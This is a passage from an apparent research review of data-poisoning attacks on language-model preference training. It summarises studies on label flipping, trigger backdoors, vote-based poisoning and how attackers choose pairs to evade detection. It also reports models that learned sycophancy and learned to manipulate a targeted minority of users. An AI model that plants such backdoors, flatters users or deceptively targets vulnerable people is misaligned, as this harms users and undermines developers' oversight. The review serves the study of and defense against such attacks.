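They poisoned two datasets, one with 349,000 pairs derived from votes on Reddit and one with 44,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A language model rewrote preferred answers so that they mentioned the target with the desired sentiment. In most of the injected pairs, a rewritten answer was labeled better than an ordinary rejected answer. In others, either a rewritten answer or an ordinary rejected answer was labeled better than one that mentioned the target with the opposite sentiment. They added 3,500 pairs to the Reddit data (1 percent) and 2,000 to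 Anthropic's (4.6 percent). They also added the rewritten answers to the supervised fine-tuning data, at rates of 5.1 percent for Reddit and 2.3 percent for Anthropic.

The reward models, which had 3 billion parameters, learned the bias easily. They scored the rewritten answer above the one people had originally preferred in 90 percent of cases for the Reddit data and 88 percent for Anthropic's. Clean reward models did so in 65 and 22 percent of cases, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not change.

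For the reinforcement learning stage, Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N training instead of PPO. In each of three rounds, an 11-billion-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model learned to imitate the chosen answers. With Anthropic's data, the share of answers that mentioned Coca-Cola favourably rose from 8 percent before training to 56, 97 and almost 100 percent after the three rounds. Disparagement was harder to produce, and for Coca-Cola it rose only from 0.8 to 11 percent. Across six targets, two sentiments and two datasets, the attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, with success defined as a rising trend that reached at least 10 percent.

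Best-of-N training gives rare answers a good chance to be found. If a share $q$ of the model's answers mention the target as desired, the chance that at least one of 32 does so is

$$1 - (1-q)^{32}$$

This is 82 percent when $q$ is 5.3 percent, but 3 percent when $q$ is 0.1 percent. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model already produced the desired mention more than 5.3 percent of the time. With one exception, success also required a reward model that favoured the rewritten answers over the originally preferred ones at least 82.8 percent of the time. Both thresholds come from 24 runs with one family of models, so they may be quite different for other systems.

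The team therefore asked what would happen if the developer took the two training datasets from different sources, so that only the fine-tuning data was poisoned. They had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers. In the early rounds, it selected few answers that mentioned the target, even though such answers were available. Once most answers mentioned the target, it selected them too. This supports using separate sources, but the evidence is indirect because the team did not retrain the language model on the clean reward model's choices.

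The experiment also shows that an attack can be too strong to stay hidden, since people would soon notice a model that brings up Coca-Cola in nearly every answer, whatever the question. Using fewer poisoned pairs might make the attack harder to notice. With only 1,000 pairs added to Anthropic's data, the reward models still favoured rewritten answers over the originally preferred ones 86 percent of the time, but they became much worse at telling praise from disparagement. The team did not use these reward models to train a language model.

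### Longer answers from flipped labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, came closer to an attack that could pass for honest disagreement. Their method, RankPoison, changes only labels, with the aim of making the model write longer answers, which cost more where companies charge by length.

The method starts with pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one. It keeps those whose two answers get similar quality scores from a clean reward model, then flips the preference labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length. Wang and colleagues added the quality filter to keep the model safe, but it also places the flips on near-ties, where honest annotators disagree most. The difference in length helps the flips pass for ordinary disagreement too, because length was the most common source of disagreement in the datasets Zhang and colleagues examined.

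In one experiment, researchers flipped 5 percent of the harmlessness labels in a dataset of 330,000 pairs and trained a 7B LLaMA model with PPO. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (short chunks of text), and the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73 percent of prompts. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 to 9.9 percent. When they flipped the same number of labels at random among pairs whose preferred answer was shorter, answers averaged 74 tokens and 13.7 percent were harmful.

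Carefully choosing which labels to flip helped here, unlike in the jailbreak experiment. This is probably because the attacker has to outweigh honest labels that also bear on length, whereas no honest labels bear on a secret word. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, however, RankPoison no longer had a clear advantage over random flips.

Wang and colleagues also tried a backdoor triggered by the word "How" in a question. Real users often ask such questions, so the attacker does not have to edit any prompts. The backdoor also strongly affected answers to questions without the trigger. Average answer length rose from 65 to 81 tokens with the trigger, but also from 62 to 71 without it. Harmful answers to questions without the trigger rose from 8.5 to 14.3 percent, an increase that routine safety testing might catch.

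The same method can change other aspects of style much more. When the attacker flipped 5 percent of labels to favor answers with more exclamation marks, the measured frequency of those marks in the finished model's answers rose from 1.7 to 76.3 percent.

The attacker needs access to the whole dataset to choose these flips, which Wang and colleagues name as a limitation. They also acknowledge that the attack is less effective because it poisons only the reward model and gives the attacker no direct influence over the reinforcement learning stage. Longer answers are also a mild harm, and an attacker with a more dangerous goal would find fewer near-ties to flip.

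### Newer models

The closest thing to a recent replication is *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It used the same Anthropic harmlessness data and PPO as the 2023 experiment, but with Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight model family. It also poisoned the fine-tuning data and the preference pairs separately, which the earlier experiment had not done.

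Poisoned preference pairs alone achieved almost nothing, even at 5 percent. Poisoned fine-tuning data alone worked at first. With 2 percent of the refusal examples poisoned, which is about 90 examples, the models complied with more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Reinforcement learning with a clean reward model then brought this close to zero. But when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both datasets, the backdoor survived in the larger models. The smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, resisted even with 10 percent of the preference pairs poisoned. (The caption of one chart attributes a successful combined attack to this same model, so the separate results for Llama-3 8B are firmer evidence.)

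This casts doubt on the usual reading of the 5 percent figure. Rando and Tramèr included poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning "out of simplicity" and state in a footnote that the attack also works without them, but Sanderson and colleagues found otherwise. The two studies differ in their fine-tuning data, triggers and training settings, so the newer one does not refute the older. Still, the newer result is consistent with the explanation that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally, and with the 5.3 percent threshold for mentions of a target. An attack through labels alone may need more than 5 percent, or may not work at all on some models.

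Developers should be careful about reusing preference data. If the preferred answers also serve as fine-tuning examples, as they did in the jailbreak experiment, a single flipped label poisons both fine-tuning and preference training.

Clean reinforcement learning does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data survived later clean training in some designs, and the reinforcement learning stage weakened them only modestly. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor planted earlier. Neither study poisons human feedback, so they provide evidence about whether a backdoor lasts but not about how many poisoned labels it takes to create one.

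Two other recent papers with similar labels do not test reinforcement learning from human feedback. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack on RLHF but trains with DPO. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) plants a jailbreak backdoor with about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2 percent of the data, but its reinforcement learning uses a program, not human feedback, to check the answers.

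The largest gap in the evidence concerns feedback collected during training. The three older attacks and the 2026 near-replication all used preference data collected in advance, but some developers collect new labels as the model improves. This could help an attacker, who could reward harmful answers as soon as the model starts to write them, though honest annotators would also see those answers and mark them down. Rando and Tramèr warn that their attack might behave differently with feedback collected this way. In an appendix to their 2026 paper on label flips in DPO, Yang and colleagues cite seven experimental papers on poisoning fixed preference datasets and only one, from 2025, on attacking preferences gathered during training. No published study appears to have repeated the universal jailbreak experiment with human feedback collected during training, or with a model larger than 13 billion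 parameters.

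## Is direct preference optimization easier to poison?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is easier to poison than reinforcement learning if the attacker can choose which pairs to corrupt, and about equally hard if the flips are random. The often-quoted claim that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data can compromise DPO, while the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO takes at least 4 percent, comes from *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan et al., AAAI 2025). The 0.5 percent attack needs several passes over the training data and an attacker who has already trained a clean model on the same dataset. A survey, *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), repeats both numbers without their conditions.

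### Choosing which labels to flip

The attacker first trains that clean model and uses it to measure, for each pair, how much training raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They then flip the labels of the pairs with the largest increases. In the backdoor version, they also add a trigger to the end of each poisoned prompt.

The gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction and size of a training step, shows why these flips carry the most weight. For a single pair it is

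$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the two implied rewards, and the attacker ranks the pairs by it. The bracket gives the direction of the step and $\sigma(-m)$ its weight. If the clean model has reached $m = 3$ on a pair, the correct label has a weight of only 0.05, because there is little left to learn from it. Flipping the label reverses the direction and raises the weight to 0.95. On a near-tie, where $m$ is close to 0, a flipped label would have a weight of about 0.5, so flipping the pair with $m = 3$ gives the attacker almost twice the weight.

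This advantage takes time to build up. The scores come from the attacker's trained copy, but every pair has the same weight at the start of the developer's own training, as Jian and Yang (2026) note in *DPOison-VL*, their study of models that take images as well as text. The selected flips gain weight only as honest pairs teach the model to favour the answers that the flips mark as worse.

The weights are probably only part of the explanation. In log-linear models, a flip causes a fixed shift that does not depend on $m$, because the honest weight removed and the opposing weight added always sum to 1. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also derives this shift. A high score may simply indicate that the features of the two answers differ a lot, in which case each selected flip pushes the model further.

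### What 0.5 percent achieves

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same 42,500 harmlessness pairs as Rando and Tramèr, so 0.5 percent is again about 212 pairs. They trained three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) and tested them on 200 prompts. GPT-4 rated the answers for harm. On its scale, 1 is a refusal, 3 is an answer that engages with the harmful request without warnings, and 5 is full compliance. These are the ratings for Llama 2 7B with the trigger in the prompt:

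| Poisoning rate | Random flips, 2 epochs | Selected flips, 2 epochs | Random flips, 5 epochs | Selected flips, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Selected flips at 0.5 percent did almost no harm after two epochs, but after five they did about as much as random flips at 4 percent (3.42 against 3.43). The gap of 0.10 after two epochs means little, because the ratings have no error bars and random flips at 5 percent unexpectedly came out half a point below random flips at 4 percent. The gap of 1.16 after five epochs is much harder to attribute to chance, especially since it had widened with every epoch.

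0.5 percent looks less like a general threshold given the results for the other two models. For these, the researchers reported how much a clean reward model's scores differed between answers with and without the trigger. A larger difference means a stronger backdoor. On Mistral, selected flips at 0.5 percent produced a difference of 0.29 after two epochs and 1.62 after five, while random flips at 4 percent produced 3.01 after five. Gemma was poisoned sooner, with selected flips at 0.5 percent producing 2.65 after two epochs, but random flips at 4 percent produced 4.72 in the same time.

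Selected flips at 1 percent did better. After five epochs they scored 2.95 on Llama 2, 5.00 on Gemma and 4.57 on Mistral, compared with 3.02, 5.25 and 3.01 for random flips at 4 percent. Selection therefore seems to have let the attacker use about a quarter as many pairs. The eightfold reduction in the headline holds for only one model on one measure.

Developers may not train for as many as five epochs. Jian and Yang used two in their own DPO experiments. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ made the backdoor stronger.

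Ranking pairs by how well their gradients lined up with the average gradient worked better than choosing them at random but worse than the simple score. Spreading the selected pairs over different kinds of harmful request made no clear difference.

### Is reinforcement learning safer?

There is little sign that direct preference optimization (DPO) is easier to poison than PPO when the attacker flips pairs at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned a random 10 percent of the pairs, then trained one model with PPO and another with DPO. They trained DPO for two epochs to match one epoch for the reward model and one for PPO, and the two backdoors were about equally strong. They conclude that both methods become vulnerable when around 4 to 5 percent of pairs are poisoned at random.

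The difference lies in how the pairs to poison are selected. Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning the pairs with the largest reward gap, which is nearly the same idea, and gained no consistent advantage. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of reinforcement learning weaken a carefully chosen attack. That is plausible, but Rando and Tramèr's figures for selection measure the accuracy of reward models, before the second stage begins. Comparing those figures with the harmfulness of finished DPO models doesn't show where the difference arises or how much of it is noise.

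Theory gives a more favourable view of DPO, at a price. Nika and colleagues study an attacker who injects pairs to pull a log-linear model towards target parameters $\theta^\dagger$. For DPO, the number of injected pairs $\hat n$ must satisfy

$$\hat n \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{\xi}\big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\big)^2-\bar n$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the parameters of the reference policy, $\epsilon$ is how far from the target the attacker can afford to land, $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs, and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28. The bound grows with the square of the distance to the target. Nika and colleagues infer that the further the attacker wants to move the model, the more DPO resists compared with RLHF.

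The bound depends on $\lambda$, the strength of an extra penalty on moving the parameters away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO loss has no such penalty, and with $\lambda = 0$ the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The bound also falls below zero when the clean dataset is large, because the formula subtracts the dataset's size. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this second limit and argue that real attackers want behaviour far from the reference policy. Even so, the result gives little assurance to a developer who uses ordinary DPO on tens of thousands of pairs.

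### Who could choose the pairs?

Ranking the pairs is realistic mainly for the supplier of a dataset, and only if the developer starts from a model with downloadable weights.

An attacker without access to the target model could rank the pairs with a different model and hope that the ranking carries over. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the top 0.5 percent of the rankings from their three models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of the pairs, or about 47 of 212, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Two random selections of this size would have about one pair in common, so the overlap between Mistral and Gemma is well above chance. But the team did not report poisoning one model with pairs selected using another. A pair outside the other model's top 0.5 percent may still be in its top 5 percent, and flipping it may do nearly as much damage, or it may do no more than flipping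 a random pair.

Selecting pairs by score also makes the poisoning easier to detect. The clean model is most confident in the honest label on the highest-scoring pairs, and honest annotators rarely mislabel such pairs. The automatic filters the team tried had mixed success, but a person who rechecked a handful of these pairs would probably find the labels strange, even before noticing a trigger at the end of the prompt.

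### Flips without a trigger

An annotator who only labels cannot add a trigger, and the results for this attacker are much less alarming. In tests on Mistral, Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without changing the prompts. They needed to flip about 25 percent of the data, which they call impractical, even when they selected the pairs. This had as much effect as flipping 50 percent at random. Random flips with a trigger worked better than selected flips without one.

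Flipping a quarter of all labels at random would also be hard to hide. If honest annotators agree 73 percent of the time, the flips would lower agreement to about 56 percent, below nearly every figure that data teams have published for human annotators. An attacker would need to control more than 10,000 of the 42,500 pairs.

That experiment, however, aimed to make a model harmful in general, which the whole harmlessness dataset works against. Less of the data works against a change in style, such as longer answers. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues flipped 5 percent of labels using RankPoison, Wang and colleagues' method for making answers longer, and trained three models with DPO for three epochs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 74,000 safety-related pairs, answers from Llama 2 7B grew by 29 percent. Wang and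 colleagues had achieved 37 percent with PPO on a model of the same size, so here too DPO looks no more fragile than PPO. On 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, the same model's answers grew by 108 percent, though with a standard error of 36 percentage points.

### Getting the same effect from fewer flips

Kusaka and colleagues wanted to know how many of those flips the attack could do without. Their method takes the labels that an existing attack produces and looks for a smaller set of flips that would train the same reward model. It rests on a property of reward models whose features $\phi$ stay fixed during training. The labels affect such a model only through one sum over the pairs:

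$$\sum_i \theta_i\,\big[\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,z_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ and $z_i$ are the two answers to prompt $x_i$ and $\theta_i$ is the share of labels that favour $y_i$. Any two sets of labels with the same sum lead to the same rewards. In the simplest case, one flip on a pair whose answers differ twice as much can replace two flips. When a dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, a great many sets of labels share the same sum, and a standard optimization technique called linear programming can find the cheapest. Because labels are whole votes, the solution then has to be rounded, which costs some accuracy.

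Language models do change their features during DPO, so the researchers used the features from before training as an approximation. The results were as follows, with the increase in answer length measured against a model trained on clean labels:

| Dataset and model | Length increase, original 5% of flips | Length increase, reduced flips | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13.4% |
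| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 25% | 37% | 8.2% |
| Anthropic, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30.4% |
| Anthropic, Llama 2 7B | 108% | 87% | 29.8% |
| Anthropic, Llama 2 13B | 163% | 127% | 20.0% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the method reduced the share of flipped labels only slightly, from 5 percent to between 4.3 and 4.6 percent, and the attack lost little or no strength. On Anthropic's larger dataset, the share fell to between 3.5 and 4 percent, but the attack weakened on all three models, and its effect halved on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Flipping fewer labels with the original method would also have weakened the attack, and the main results do not include that method at 3.5 percent, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from the new method and how much from accepting a weaker attack. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs,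 the method did not reduce the number of flipped labels because the models had more features than there were pairs.

The pattern is still a minor concern for developers, because collecting more data of the same kind gives this attacker more ways to reach the same result. In the experiments with artificial data, the attacker could get by with fewer flips once the pairs outnumbered the features by about five to one, and for random flips the reduction grew with the size of the dataset.

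Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator who can change only labels. But their method uses the whole labelled dataset and the model's features, so it suits an annotator with inside access, or a supplier. The method also accounts for how many labels are flipped but not for how conspicuous the flips are. RankPoison's quality filter keeps its flips on pairs of similar quality, and the linear program has no such constraint. An attack with 30 percent fewer flips could therefore be easier to spot than the one it replaces, if the remaining flips fall on pairs where one response is clearly better.

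### Learning a preference without acting on it

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that a poisoned preference learned through DPO does not always show up in the model's answers, even though DPO trains the language model directly. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the attack was meant to make the model volunteer negative opinions about it. Poisoned pairs made up 10 percent of the data, and training lasted one epoch. On held-out prompts, the attack succeeded 30 percent of the time with Pythia, an open research model, and 7 percent of the time with a Qwen model.

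The models had learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly. The share of poisoned training pairs on which they favoured the attacker's answer rose from 6.5 to 98.7 percent for Pythia and from 1.3 to 99.6 percent for Qwen. But DPO only compares the two answers in a pair, so a model can learn to rank the attacker's answer above the honest one and still write neither, because many other answers remain more likely than both. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* offers this as a possible explanation. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where a corrupted reward model does not always produce a corrupted language model.

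*LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a study of poisoning through user votes, also found modest effects with DPO. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the planted content appeared in 5 percent of open-ended answers. A poisoning rate that is enough for one goal, model and length of training is a poor guide to the rate needed for another combination.

### Narrow mistakes, and poison with correct labels

Jian and Yang report the lowest poisoning rates for an attack without a trigger. They wanted models to make one specific mistake about ordinary photographs. As a baseline, they added pairs with flipped labels about unaltered images, such as a photograph of Donald Trump with "Joe Biden" marked as the better answer. Their own attack used only correctly labelled photographs of Biden, with the pixels changed too slightly for a person to notice, so that training on them would push the model towards misidentifying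 Trump. The success rates below are for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba, on photographs it had not seen in training.

| Mistake | Poisoning rate | Success with flipped labels | Success with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump identified as Biden | 2% | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| Red car called blue | 5% | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| Red traffic light called green | 2% | 98.5% | 98.0% |

A model trained on clean data made these mistakes at most 1 percent of the time, and adding random noise to the images instead of calculated changes achieved almost nothing.

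The flipped labels matter most for an attacker who can only label. They worked at 2 to 5 percent, far below the 25 percent that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed, probably because every flip concerned the same narrow question and few honest labels contradicted them. These flips would not pass for honest disagreement, though, since nobody sincerely calls a red car blue. Flips on a narrow question that people do disagree about would look more like honest disagreement, but there might then be more honest labels on each side.

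The altered images avoid that problem. An auditor who rechecked every label would find them all correct, and agreement between annotators would not change. But the attacker must control the images and have a copy of the developer's starting model, which again suggests a data supplier rather than a hired annotator.

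## Can an ordinary user poison a model with upvotes and downvotes?

An ordinary user can change a small model's behaviour through votes alone, but success depends heavily on what the user wants the model to learn. In *LLM Hypnosis*, researchers at MIT simulated an attacker who supplied 200 of the 2,000 rated answers used for training. The trained model wrote insecure code in 60 percent of its answers to coding tasks. Attempts to make it state false facts in its own words mostly failed, even with ten times as many poisoned examples.

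Users cannot write the model's answers, so an attacker who wants to plant a claim must get the model to write it some of the time and then upvote those answers.

### Why the answer must be neither rare nor certain

The main experiments used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a training method that learns from single ratings and therefore suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its loss, in simplified form, is

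$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\log\rho_\theta(x,y)-z_0(x)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and the baseline $z_0(x)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the reference policy on that prompt. An upvote trains the model to give the answer more often than the reference policy does, and a downvote trains it to give the answer less often.

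Suppose the model has only two possible answers to a prompt, and gives the unwanted one with probability $p$. The attacker can upvote that answer only when it appears, which also happens with probability $p$. Each upvote then raises the log-odds of the unwanted answer by an amount proportional to $1-p$, which is the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the log-odds. The average push per prompt is therefore proportional to

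$$p\,(1-p)$$

Over 200 prompts, the total is 50 when $p$ is one half, but only about 2 when $p$ is 1 percent or 99 percent. The attacker gets only about two answers to reward at 1 percent, and although they get 198 at 99 percent, each vote barely changes the model. Downvoting the normal answer as well doubles each total.

The implied reward, $\log\rho_\theta$, starts at zero for every prompt, as in DPO. *LLM Hypnosis* also attributes the attack's strength to prompts where this reward starts near zero, but that condition doesn't single out any prompts, so $p(1-p)$ is the better explanation.

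The researchers wrote prompts that contained the planted claim and let the model either repeat it or answer normally. GPT-5 repeated the claim 43 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for Qwen 2.5 and 68 percent for Zephyr, the two 7-billion-parameter models in the study. An attacker could therefore get a response to upvote from a much stronger model almost as often as from Qwen 2.5. The researchers trained only the two small models, so the study doesn't show whether such votes would change GPT-5.

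These prompts also make the attack easier to spot, because anyone who opened the conversation would see that the user supplied the claim. An attacker who asked natural questions and voted on natural answers would leave no such evidence, but could reinforce only what the model already writes sometimes. *LLM Hypnosis* did not test that version of the attack.

### What the votes changed

The main-text results are for Zephyr. The other 1,800 examples came from a public preference dataset, which stood in for honest users' votes. The researchers built the interaction logs themselves, so no real person voted. They tested the trained model by asking it to choose between a normal statement and a planted one, and by letting it answer freely.

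| Planted content | Training | Planted option chosen | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | KTO | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | KTO | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals | DPO | 11% | 5% |

The rise from 5 to 51 percent is large, but it only brings the model to about the 50 percent it would score by picking between two statements at random. The higher figure, 65 percent, came from prompts that also included the question the attacker wanted to corrupt, and even then the model only leaned towards the false claim.

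Poisoning worked better with the false news items, such as a report of a 9 percent fall in the stock market. It had little firm knowledge to overcome, since the model had already chosen the false option a third of the time before poisoning.

Both kinds of false claim nearly disappeared in open-ended answers. The researchers tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10 to 40 percent of them poisoned, and the model kept reverting to what it had learned before. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the planted content appeared in 16 percent of answers. The researchers expect more votes to close the gap, but an ordinary user is unlikely to be able to supply half of all feedback.

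This weakness is due in large part to how little a voter controls. When the researchers kept the poisoning rate at 10 percent but wrote the poisoned examples directly, as a dataset supplier could, the model chose the falsehood 97 percent of the time and repeated it in 93 percent of open-ended answers. Preference training can evidently teach a model new "facts", but voting on answers to contrived prompts is a poor way to do it.

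Insecure code was the exception. The planted flaw was a setting that turns off the check on a website's security certificate, which can let an eavesdropper intercept or alter the data. The model could already write code with or without the flaw, and the researchers suggest that shifting it between familiar behaviours is easier than overriding its knowledge. This agrees with the reinforcement learning experiments, in which behaviour the model already showed occasionally was the easiest to strengthen. But the coding tasks closely resembled those in the poisoned examples, so the 60 percent figure does not apply to code in general.

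The DPO results are much weaker than the KTO results, although the paper calls them comparable. The DPO figure is 11 percent, compared with choice rates of 51 or 65 percent for KTO. The paper doesn't make clear whether 11 percent is the choice rate itself or the increase over the untrained model.

The poisoning would be hard to notice in routine testing, because scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed in most of the experiments.

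### Do user votes enter training?

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

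Nobody attacked the model. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this probably made the problem worse. It does not blame the votes alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

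Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial could not have corrected the training signal very well, because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings. A model trained on poisoned votes could pass this kind of trial for the same reason, if users liked the planted behaviour or didn't notice it.

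The episode is weaker evidence about deliberate poisoning, because many honest users leaned in the same direction at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A handful of attackers would be in the minority, except on a subject that few others vote on. But people noticed the flattery within days because it affected so many conversations, and a change confined to one rare subject could last much longer.

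In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" since the rollback, but it still collects votes for training. According to its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, current in August 2026, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out of training.

Other companies reserve similar rights. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company stores a conversation for up to five years when a user clicks the thumbs button, and may use the feedback to train models after separating it from the user's ID. The separation protects privacy, but staff who later examine the training data cannot easily see that one person cast hundreds of similar votes, so any limit on a single account's weight has to be applied before that separation. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*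 tells users that specially trained teams review their feedback and that Google uses it to develop machine-learning technologies. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its platform for developers, covers thumbs ratings and votes between two outputs.

Like Anthropic's training summary, these policies leave open whether a thumbs-up becomes a training label. A company could instead use votes to choose which conversations to show a paid annotator, who would supply the label. A poisoned vote would then do much less harm.

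### How votes become rewards

Meta has published a more detailed account, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, both trained on annotators' preferences, and tested the resulting language models on live users. When they gave the heart signal its highest weight, the share of answers that received a heart rose by 28 percent.

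The model also learned from users' votes to say goodbye too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant chat. After training, the share of answers containing the word rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn.

An attacker could try to create such a tilt on purpose. Only about 0.1 percent of Meta AI's messages received a heart, so ordinary users would leave about ten hearts on a subject that came up in 10,000 messages. Ten more from an attacker would double the rate. Han and colleagues did not study attackers, and a reward model would learn less reliably from twenty examples than from the thousands behind "bye". Still, someone who votes on every answer has far more influence than a typical user, who almost never votes.

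Han and colleagues knew that some feedback was adversarial and left most of it in. They tried filtering out votes that punished the model for refusing unsafe requests, but this helped only slightly, and they relied on the safety reward model instead. That reward model would offer little protection against a false claim that sounds harmless, and the heart-based reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

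Both OpenAI and Meta describe votes as one reward signal among several in reinforcement learning. *LLM Hypnosis* trained the language model directly on the votes, without a separate reward model, despite the "RLHF" in its full title. In the earlier reinforcement learning experiments, poisoned preferences often corrupted the reward model without changing the finished model much. A voting attack could therefore have less effect on these companies' systems than it had in the MIT experiments.

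Some developers infer feedback from users' behavior instead of waiting for a vote. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards. Cursor tracks outcomes such as whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. It can release a new version of the model every five hours, after testing it. An attacker would have to fake plausible work instead of clicking a button, but could see its effect the same day and adjust.

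### Ten percent is not a low rate

One person could easily cast 200 votes, but they made up 10 percent of the data in *LLM Hypnosis* only because the dataset was small. Meta's reward model learned from a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, so an attacker would need 10,000 hearts to supply a tenth of the positive votes alone. The claim in the *LLM Hypnosis* abstract that "a single unprivileged user" can change a model for everyone fits a small dataset much better than a large one. But the paper also found a strong effect on multiple-choice answers with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, which suggests that the poisoned share may matter less than it seems.

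Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show that a small minority of users can change a model's behaviour without any attack. They trained Llama-3-8B with repeated rounds of KTO, using another language model to simulate the users' votes. In simulated therapy chats, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. When only 2 percent of users voted this way, the model learned to recognise them from details in their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no substantial change in the manipulative models.

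The 2 percent figure understates the influence of the malicious votes, because no honest votes countered them within the group that the model learned to recognise. The secret word gave the universal jailbreak attack the same advantage. Real people would also vote less consistently than a language model told how to vote. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which the voters rated new answers from the model as it changed, as a deployed chatbot's users do.

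### Would false votes stand out?

User votes are so unreliable that a false one would rarely attract attention. The best public figures come from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the US public in 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers judge a sample of the chatbot's messages and compared the majority verdict with the users' feedback.

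| User feedback on the message | Crowdworkers rated it good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| No vote | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, "off topic" | 38.4% |

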